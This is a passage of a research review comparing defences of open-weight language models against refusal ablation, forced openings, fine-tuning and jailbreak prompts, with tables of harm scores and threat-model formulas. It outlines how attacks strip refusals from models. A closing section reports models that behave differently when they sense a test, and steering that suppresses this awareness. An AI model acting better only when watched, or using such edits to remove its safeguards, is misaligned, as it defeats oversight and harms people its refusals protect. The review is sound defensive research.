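Estimates of the attack's strength also vary widely. On Llama-3.1 8B, Mishra and colleagues report 98 percent success when the reply is forced to begin with "Here". Kuo and colleagues forced a longer agreeable opening on the same model, and a judge found harmful answers to only 10 to 20 percent of requests, depending on the benchmark. The requests and openings differed, but the use of a judge may explain much of the gap. A forced opening prevents the model from starting with a stock refusal, so scoring replies against a list of refusal phrases may count the attack as a success even if the rest of the reply is harmless.

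The contrast between forced openings and internal attacks also appears under a different judge. Across Brugere and colleagues' eight models, latent training reduced average harm to 0.003 under forced openings but only to 0.436 under ablation. A model can clearly resist this particular text attack and still fail against an internal attack.

### Seven defences, five attacks and eight models

The largest comparison so far is the one that Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026. They tested their own defence, INSEP, and six others on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. One of the five attacks was a forced opening. The other four edited the weights:

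- removing a single refusal direction
- affine editing, which removes the same direction but adds an offset based on harmless requests
- removing several local directions
- Heretic, which searches for the best edit automatically

INSEP trains a model so that the usual way of estimating the refusal direction no longer works. Kuo and colleagues introduced abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which repeats the attack during training and makes harmful answers less likely afterwards. Representation rerouting is also called circuit breaking. Booster aims to resist harmful fine-tuning. The other three defences were ReFAT, latent adversarial training and refusal aliases, which replace the refusal signal with random vectors.

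Harm scores alone can reward a broken model, because gibberish and evasions are harmless. The researchers therefore combined harm with the quality of the model's answers:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU after / MMLU before)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On Gemma-2 2B, for example, refusal aliases cut harm to 0.007, but only 17 percent of replies were direct and MMLU accuracy fell from 58.2 to 28.5 percent. The score was

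0.993 × 0.170 × (0.285 / 0.582) ≈ 0.083

which is far below the undefended model's 0.660.

The table's first four columns of figures show average harm (lower is better), and the last two show the combined score (higher is better). The first combined score uses harm averaged over the five attacks, and the second uses harm from the most harmful attack on each model.

| Defence | One direction | Affine edit | Heretic | Forced opening | Score, average attack | Score, worst attack |
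|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| ART | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Booster | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
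| None | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Of the seven defences, latent adversarial training had the lowest harm under affine editing and forced openings, but the second-highest when the attacker removed a single direction. Affine editing and single-direction removal are both forms of refusal ablation, so a small change in how a tester ablates refusal can change the ranking.

Averaging over attacks can hide a serious weakness. When the researchers tuned representation rerouting on Qwen2.5 7B, its best score rose from 0.459 to 0.763. Removing a single direction still produced harm of 0.824, because they had used only affine editing and forced openings in the tuning. With that harm value, the formula gives the tuned model a worst-attack score of about 0.16.

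INSEP has a large lead, but the comparison favoured it. The attackers estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, though on Llama-3.2 1B INSEP also withstood an attack based on unrelated prompts, with harm of 0.033 compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. INSEP also trains against forced openings, one of the attacks in the comparison, but it still ranks first on average when that attack is left out.

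The results for ReFAT and ART may underestimate those defences. Neither has public code, so Brugere and colleagues wrote their own versions. Their ReFAT models did worse than undefended ones under four of the five attacks, which conflicts with Yu and colleagues' results. Brugere and colleagues also acknowledge that ART's published learning rate is too low for their form of training, but they corrected it on only two of the eight models. On five of the other six, removing a single direction did more harm with ART than without it.

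### The fine-tuning test left out of the ranking

Brugere and colleagues also tried 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2 1B. Afterwards, the undefended model scored 0.727 for harm and the seven defended versions scored between 0.705 and 0.790, with four of them more harmful than the undefended model. The defended versions' scores varied much more under the strongest form of abliteration, from 0.004 to 0.701.

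The main comparison leaves out fine-tuning because it did not distinguish between the defences, and because the researchers consider it a different threat with its own literature. That makes sense for ranking defences against abliteration, but someone deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know that a short fine-tuning run can undo all seven.

Including fine-tuning would change the worst-attack scores considerably. On this model INSEP's score is 0.78, and using its fine-tuning harm in the same formula gives

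(1 − 0.717) × 0.913 ≈ 0.26

Representation rerouting would fall from 0.64 to about 0.27, slightly ahead of INSEP. The undefended model would stay at 0.16, because Heretic already did more harm than fine-tuning.

### Defences against fine-tuning that fall to ablation

Kuo and colleagues showed the opposite failure in May 2026. They studied two defences that are designed to withstand fine-tuning, but not attacks that involve no training. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses after them. SEAM links harmful and harmless learning, so that training on harmful examples damages the model's general abilities.

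On Llama-3.1 8B, the 96-variant ablation attack raised SEAM's rate of harmful answers from 2 to 73 percent on one benchmark and from 0 to 96 percent on another. TAR's rate rose less, from 5 to 26 percent and from 4 to 62 percent. Kuo and colleagues attribute both failures to harmful knowledge that the models retain from pretraining.

TAR made the model more resistant but lowered its MMLU accuracy from 68.0 percent to 47.4 percent. A weaker model may give fewer harmful answers simply because its answers are worse.

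In a separate experiment with the same starting model, they compared more defences under both kinds of attack. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Among the single defences, ART was the best against ablation and the worst against fine-tuning. TAR was the best against fine-tuning but only third against ablation. Combining the two defences kept most of the benefit of each, though ablation still succeeded on two thirds of requests.

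Ablation succeeded on 83 percent of requests to TAR's model in this experiment, compared with 26 percent in the same paper's earlier experiment on the same benchmark. A defence's result can therefore depend heavily on the experimental set-up.

These results also weaken the case for leaving fine-tuning out of a ranking, since its success rates ranged from 50.4 to 76.8 percent across the defences. Brugere and colleagues saw so little difference between their seven defences under fine-tuning, which may be because only Booster was designed to resist it.

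### Removing the weakness or hiding it

A defence can resist ablation because refusal no longer depends on a single direction, or because the attacker can no longer find the direction it depends on. In the second case, a better search method would defeat the defence.

INSEP aims at the attacker's estimate. At each layer, it measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction:

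separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

In the two-dimensional example, harmful requests average 4 along r and harmless ones average 1. If each group has a variance of 0.5, separability is 3² / 1 = 9. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 2.0, separability falls to 0.01. An attacker who subtracts one average from the other then gets a vector that is mostly noise. Other parts of the training objective preserve the model's refusals and helpful answers, so the model has to base refusal on something other than this difference in averages.

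Some evidence suggests that INSEP does more than hide the direction. In the trained Llama-3.2 1B, harmful and harmless requests were almost indistinguishable along the usual estimate, but an attacker could still find another direction that separated them almost perfectly. Removing that direction did not stop the model from refusing, and produced harm of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 on the undefended model.

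Searching more token positions restored part of the attack's effect. Worst-case harm reached 0.33 when attackers could estimate the direction at any of the last five tokens of the prompt, compared with about 0.15 when they used only the last. Training INSEP at all five positions reduced worst-case harm to 0.13. Coalson and Hong tested their own defence against an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, but Brugere and colleagues did not run this test.

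Refusal aliases more clearly hide the weakness. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they replace the refusal signal with small random vectors. Corrections to later matrices make them respond as if the original signal were still there. If W is a writing matrix, the rows of R are the refusal directions, and the rows of A are their random aliases, the edited matrix is

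W' = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

Suppose a layer would normally write (3, 2), with R = (1, 0) and A = (0.02, −0.01). The edited layer writes

(3, 2) + 3 × (−0.98, −0.01) = (0.06, 1.97)

The refusal component falls from 3 to 0.06, so it contributes little to the attacker's averages.

Truong acknowledges that aliases don't strengthen refusal but make the direction harder to locate, and that they are useless if the attacker can get the original weights. The August 2026 paper tested one attack on two models from 2024. On Gemma-2 9B, a score for the model's tendency to refuse after ablation rose from −16.0 to −1.3, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56.2 to 33.6 percent. On Llama-3 8B, the score rose from 5.7 to 7.8. The Llama test was weak because the undefended model still leaned towards refusal after the attack.

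Forced openings are a useful check because they don't require the attacker to estimate a direction. In Brugere and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2 1B, aliases cut harm under single-direction removal from 0.452 to 0.296 but had almost no effect under forced openings (0.448 without aliases and 0.426 with them). We would expect this if aliases interfere with the estimate but leave the refusal mechanism mostly unchanged.

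Extended refusals, which Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed in 2025, spread a refusal over more of the model's reply. This changes the model's behaviour, so it might remove some of the weakness. But ablation acts on every token, so this should help only if the later tokens rely on something other than the deleted direction. According to Brugere and colleagues' survey, the original study tested one ablation attack on three models and compared the method with no other defence. These tests are too limited to show whether a different estimate of the direction would defeat the method.

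TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, can help answer this question for other defences. Its fine-tuning attacks never compute a refusal direction, so a defence can't pass them by making that direction hard to estimate. If a model withstands ablation but fails these attacks, it may have a real defence against ablation, but its refusals are still easy to remove by fine-tuning.

### Gaps in the evidence

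Researchers have mostly tested defences for open-weight models against attacks on the weights, and jailbreak defences against prompts. Even Brugere and colleagues' comparison includes no attack that someone who controls only the user's turn could carry out. This table compares each defended model with the same model undefended. "Mixed" means the results differ between models or studies, and "not measured" means none of the studies discussed above reports a result.

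| Defence | Prompts in the user's turn | Forced opening | Ablation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Less harm | Almost no harm | Mixed | No benefit |
| ReFAT | Less harm | More harm on average | Mixed | No benefit |
| DeepRefusal | Less harm | Less harm | Less harm, but varies by model | **Not measured** |
| INSEP | **Not measured** | Less harm | Less harm | Almost no benefit |
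| ART | **Not measured** | Mixed | Mixed | No benefit |
| Refusal aliases | **Not measured** | Mixed | Less harm, often with damaged answers | Almost no benefit |
| Extended refusals | **Not measured** | **Not measured** | One attack, scored by refusal rate | **Not measured** |
| TAR | Measured only for unlearning | Mixed | Less harm, but varies by experiment | Less harm |
| SEAM | **Not measured** | Less harm | Slightly less harm | Slightly less harm |

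## Choosing between worst-case and plausible-case tests

A defence that does well against one kind of attack may do badly against another, so worst-case and plausible-case tests can favour different defences even when everyone agrees on the measurements. A developer therefore has to decide which results count.

### The two standards as formulas

Let H(d, a) be the harm that attack *a* does to a model with defence *d*, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answers. If A is the set of attacks that the threat model permits, the worst-case harm is

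worst(d) = max over a in A of H(d, a)

For the plausible case, divide the likely attackers into groups. Group j makes up a share pⱼ of all attackers, has a budget of bⱼ, and would probably choose attack aⱼ. The average harm is

plausible(d) = Σⱼ pⱼ H(d, aⱼ), with cost(aⱼ) ≤ bⱼ

The two formulas give the same number if every attacker can afford the strongest attack and chooses it.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two defences swap places:

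| Attack | Share of attackers who use it | Harm with defence A | Harm with defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known trick prompt | 90% | 2% | 12% |
| Automated search for prompts | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| Refusal ablation | 1% | 90% | 40% |
| **Worst case** | | **90%** | **40%** |
| **Plausible case** | | **3.6%** | **13.0%** |

The last row comes from the second formula:

A: 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 90 = 3.6

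B: 0.90 × 12 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 40 = 13.0

Defence B is better in the worst case, and defence A is better in the plausible case. But B would be better in both cases if more than one in six attackers used ablation and the other two groups stayed in the same proportion to each other. The two defences would be about equal in the plausible case if each successful ablation attack did 20 times as much damage as a successful prompt attack, perhaps because people who edit weights are more skilled.

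If nobody outside the company could get the weights, ablation would no longer be a permitted attack. The worst case would then be 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B, and A would do better under both standards. So people who seem to disagree about worst-case testing may instead disagree about which attacks to permit.

### Attackers adapt to published defences

The best recent evidence for worst-case testing is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

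One method used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attack prompts, and another evolved prompts with a genetic algorithm. An online competition also had over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the genetic search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while in every scenario at least one human participant succeeded.

Fixed collections of old attacks had made some defences look very strong. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model still follows it. A benchmark's standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 percent of the time, but the genetic search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack defeated representation rerouting on every HarmBench request, although that defence had been one of the better ones against weight edits in Brugere and colleagues'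 comparison.

These results are a good reason to distrust any test that uses only attacks older than the defence. They support refusal ablation less strongly, because all of these attacks produce text. Nasr and colleagues search for the worst case among prompts, so even an attacker who knows everything about the model still has to send it a message.

Engineers similarly test structures beyond the load they expect them to carry, because their forecast may be wrong and a margin of safety covers the error. Brugere and colleagues cite Che and colleagues for the view that tampering attacks give conservative estimates of worst-case capability. On that view, tampering is a kind of overload test.

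The analogy is imperfect because an overload test applies more of the same force, so the engineer knows how the result relates to ordinary traffic. Refusal ablation is more like removing a cable to see whether the bridge stays up. This is a good test of whether the bridge has spare supports, but it doesn't show how much traffic the bridge can carry. Two methods can even swap rank between the tests, as RMU and representation rerouting did in Che and colleagues' experiments.

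### Realistic rules and real attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued for testing image classifiers against plausible attackers. Most defences at the time protected against small pixel changes that kept an image within a fixed distance of the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could design a subtle pattern to put on it, but knocking the sign over is easier and needs no knowledge of machine learning.

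Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence can hold up under artificial rules and fail against a crude attack. The best defence for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, had survived many attacks that were limited in how far they could change an image. When they changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six tries. Latent adversarial training sets a similar limit on changes to activations instead of pixels, so it may leave similar gaps.

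Defences also have a cost when nobody is attacking. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. We can derive a threshold of this kind. Let q be the share of requests that come from attackers, L the performance that a defence loses on ordinary requests, and G the performance it gains under attack. The defence is worth having if

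qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (L + G)

In Xie and colleagues' DeepRefusal results, raising the probability of ablation during training from 0 to 0.5 cut GCG's success rate by 48 points and increased refusals of harmless requests by 8.5 points. The threshold is therefore 8.5 / (48 + 8.5), or 15 percent. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 1 cut GCG's success rate by only 2 more points and increased those refusals by another 21 points, which gives a threshold of 21 / (2 + 21), or 91 percent.

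These thresholds assume that a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal are equally bad. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad, G counts 100 times as much and the second threshold falls to about 10 percent. The harmless requests in the test sounded harmful, so ordinary users would get fewer refusals than this calculation assumes.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. The other authors suggested that a classifier that makes more mistakes should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of mistakes usually matters less than how easily attackers can find and repeat them. He also thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

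Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then examined roughly 9,000 phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small part of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

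They argue that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least effort, and that researchers measure effort badly. Researchers usually count queries to the model, but human skill and time matter too. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. A tester who counted only queries would miss the extra time the winners may have spent preparing.

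### Unconstrained attacks as sanity checks

A third use for very strong attacks is to check the test itself. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker with no constraints can typically get past any defence, so they consider such attackers more useful as sanity checks than as realistic threats. For instance, if an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, a classifier should stop answering "cat". If such an attack fails, the tester has probably made a mistake, or the defence is hiding a weakness.

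Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that the check works poorly for language models. Even with no limit on the text, automatic attacks often fail, and breaking a model may take a lot of manual work. A failed prompt attack could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

Ablation could fill part of this gap on models where researchers know it works. If a tester's ablation fails on an unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the cause is more likely a bug in the code than a robust model. But ablation is one particular edit rather than an unconstrained attack, so its failure on an unfamiliar model could mean only that a different edit is required.

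Gilmer and colleagues describe another useful warning sign, hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. Someone who holds the weights can also use prompts and prefilling, so the worst case against that attacker must be at least as bad as the results of those attacks. Xie and colleagues' model trained with random ablation alone withstood ablation but not prefilling, so reporting zero as the worst case against an attacker with the weights would have been badly wrong.

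### How each side can answer the other

Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that a lack of recorded incidents proves little, because victims may not know how an attacker found a working input. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites their paper and adds no search for incidents.

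An unrealistic search can also find realistic attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to find changes to a file that deceive a detector. It argues that a real attacker could use much the same strategy without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. The gradient search is then a faster substitute for a search that produces the same kind of file. This argument doesn't apply to ablation of a closed model, because ablation produces an edited model, not a prompt that someone could have found more slowly.

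Supporters of plausible-case testing can reply that Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested only whether each defence could be broken, not how difficult it was to break. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors, but that much work would deter many casual misusers. They accept that filters can block some unsophisticated attacks, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge.

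The shares in the plausible-case formula can change quickly, though. An expert may need weeks to find a jailbreak, but anyone can copy it once it is published, so today's worst-case prompt may be close to next month's plausible case. Users of a closed model can't copy a published ablation the way they could copy a prompt, because they have no access to the model's internals.

For open-weight models, the evidence about real attackers now favours testing weight edits. Ablation needs no gradients, and 10a Labs counted thousands of "uncensored" models that anyone can download. By Apruzzese and colleagues' standard of choosing the easiest method that works, an attacker who wants an open model to stop refusing would probably start with weight edits.

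### Prompts only, or weights and unlimited compute

Two defence papers from 2026 assume almost opposite threat models. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to defend against attackers who can only send prompts, which they may adapt over several turns, and cannot change the weights or the system prompt. Chua and colleagues call this "a more realistic threat". Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP to defend against attackers who have the weights and unlimited computing time, and who choose which layer to edit, how strongly, and how many directions to remove. The defender acts once, before release, and never sees the attackers' prompts.

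HARC's threat model fits a company that hosts a model, although it leaves out the company's other protections. The company can filter messages, limit how many each user sends, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and respond to new jailbreaks after discovering them. A developer that publishes weights loses all of these controls, so INSEP's assumptions fit better.

Neither threat model fits perfectly. Chua and colleagues tested HARC on Llama and Qwen models whose weights are public. Their prompt-only threat model is reasonable for a company that hosts a HARC-trained model, but not for a developer that publishes its weights. INSEP's attacker has unlimited compute, but the main comparison leaves out fine-tuning, which such an attacker could easily do. INSEP also protects only the version of a model that a developer trains with it. If the original weights are already public, as they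 were for all eight models in the study, an attacker can download those instead.

### Attackers who switch to an open model

An attacker can also avoid a well-guarded closed model by modifying an open one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely each model is to help and how useful its help would be:

value to the attacker = chance of getting an answer × usefulness of the answer

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that prompts get a closed model to help with a harmful task 5 percent of the time, and that its help is worth 100 to an attacker. An edited open model helps 95 percent of the time, and its help is worth 80. The expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for the closed model and 0.95 × 80 = 76 for the open one. Reducing the closed model's rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would make no difference to this attacker, who already prefers the open model.

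For a harder task, the open model's help might be worth only 2. Its value to the attacker would then be 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and the attacker would do better with the closed model. The closed model's resistance to prompts and the security of its weights would therefore matter a great deal.

The capability gap between open and closed models therefore affects which test is most informative. When the gap is small, ablation and fine-tuning of open models reveal more about the total risk, because determined attackers can switch to open models. When the gap is large, prompt attacks on the closed model are the more important tests. Prompt attacks are still worth testing when the gap is small, because many casual users will try whatever chatbot they already have.

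The relevant gap depends on the task and changes over time. Wallace and colleagues compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with the closed model o3 in August 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, so that comparison cannot settle a decision about current models. A useful new comparison would first fine-tune the open model and give it suitable tools, because an attacker could do both.

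### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Developers also edit activations in tests that involve no attacker. A model may behave well partly because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that this awareness explained some of the model's low deception rates.

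Anthropic's researchers tried to find out how the model would behave if it didn't recognize that it was being tested. According to Hua, they steered it along directions from a sparse autoencoder and others computed from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario was fictional or that it was real. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more.

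Mishra and colleagues write that unsafe responses were near zero in standard tests but reached 8 percent in one trial with a particular steering vector. They cite the system card for the earlier Claude 4 models, however, so the figure is only second-hand evidence of the effect's size. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that, under every attempt at suppression, the model still behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

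A test on the edited model may differ from deployment in several ways. Suppressing the model's recognition of a test leaves the scenario contrived, because the model still reads the same odd emails. The edit may also remove more than test awareness. One concept that grew stronger during training was "fake or suspicious content", and a model less sensitive to such content might behave worse in real use too. Anthropic points out that evaluation awareness might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. If so, suppressing it could remove a reminder that some real situations would also provide.

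The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that this model is significantly more likely than earlier ones to mention being tested, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

Researchers could use this distinction to check the edit by testing whether suppression moves the model's states on test prompts towards those from real conversations, and whether it does so more than random vectors of the same length. Similar states would still be weak evidence of similar behaviour, given Liu and Chen's results on hidden pathways. Stronger evidence would be that the edited model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour on comparable tasks in real use.

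The worst-case formula is a poor guide here because researchers could probably make any model behave badly if they searched for the edit that caused the most misbehaviour. They want to estimate the model's average behaviour across the situations it will encounter in use. Anthropic concludes that developers also need more realistic tests.

### Separate figures for prompts and internal edits

Mishra and colleagues propose that benchmarks report separately how easily prompts exploit a model and how easily someone can control it by changing its activations. This would prevent the common mistake of averaging results from different attacks. For the latently trained Llama-3 8B, Mishra and colleagues report 0 percent for forced openings and 91 percent for steering, and the average of about 46 percent describes neither attack.

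A single attack success rate can also hide differences between prompt attacks. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that this rate gives little information about whether an attack works consistently, transfers to other models or exploits the same weakness as another attack. They propose seven measures for attacks and three for defences.

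Two figures would still be too few, because some attacks fit neither category. Fine-tuning lets a customer change a model without seeing its activations. Prefilling is harder to classify, because Mishra and colleagues count their forced opening as a black-box attack, while Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling from their study of prompt attacks. The same prefilling result could therefore raise the prompt figure in one benchmark and be missing from another.

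Each figure also depends on which attacks the tester tries. In Young's experiments, Gemma 4 withstood the removal of one direction but not ARA. A benchmark that used only the first edit would make the model look hard to control internally, while one that used only ARA would make it look easy.

The prompt figure should count only attacks that use text a user could send. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) found in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that widely used versions of GCG often allow special tokens and other inputs that no user could enter. Small technical choices also changed GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1 8B, which ranged from 71 to 85 percent across reasonable set-ups that included a system prompt.

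Random variation adds to the uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 58 percent. Many differences between defences are smaller than the width of that interval, so a benchmark that reports separate figures without their uncertainty could still produce a misleading ranking.

A better format would have a row for each kind of access: ordinary prompts, prefilling, hosted fine-tuning and possession of the model's weights. Each row would list the strongest attack, its cost, the judge and the margin of error. Developers could then decide how much each row matters for their deployment. A company with a closed model would care most about the prompt row, but it would still need the model-weights row to judge how much damage a theft could do.
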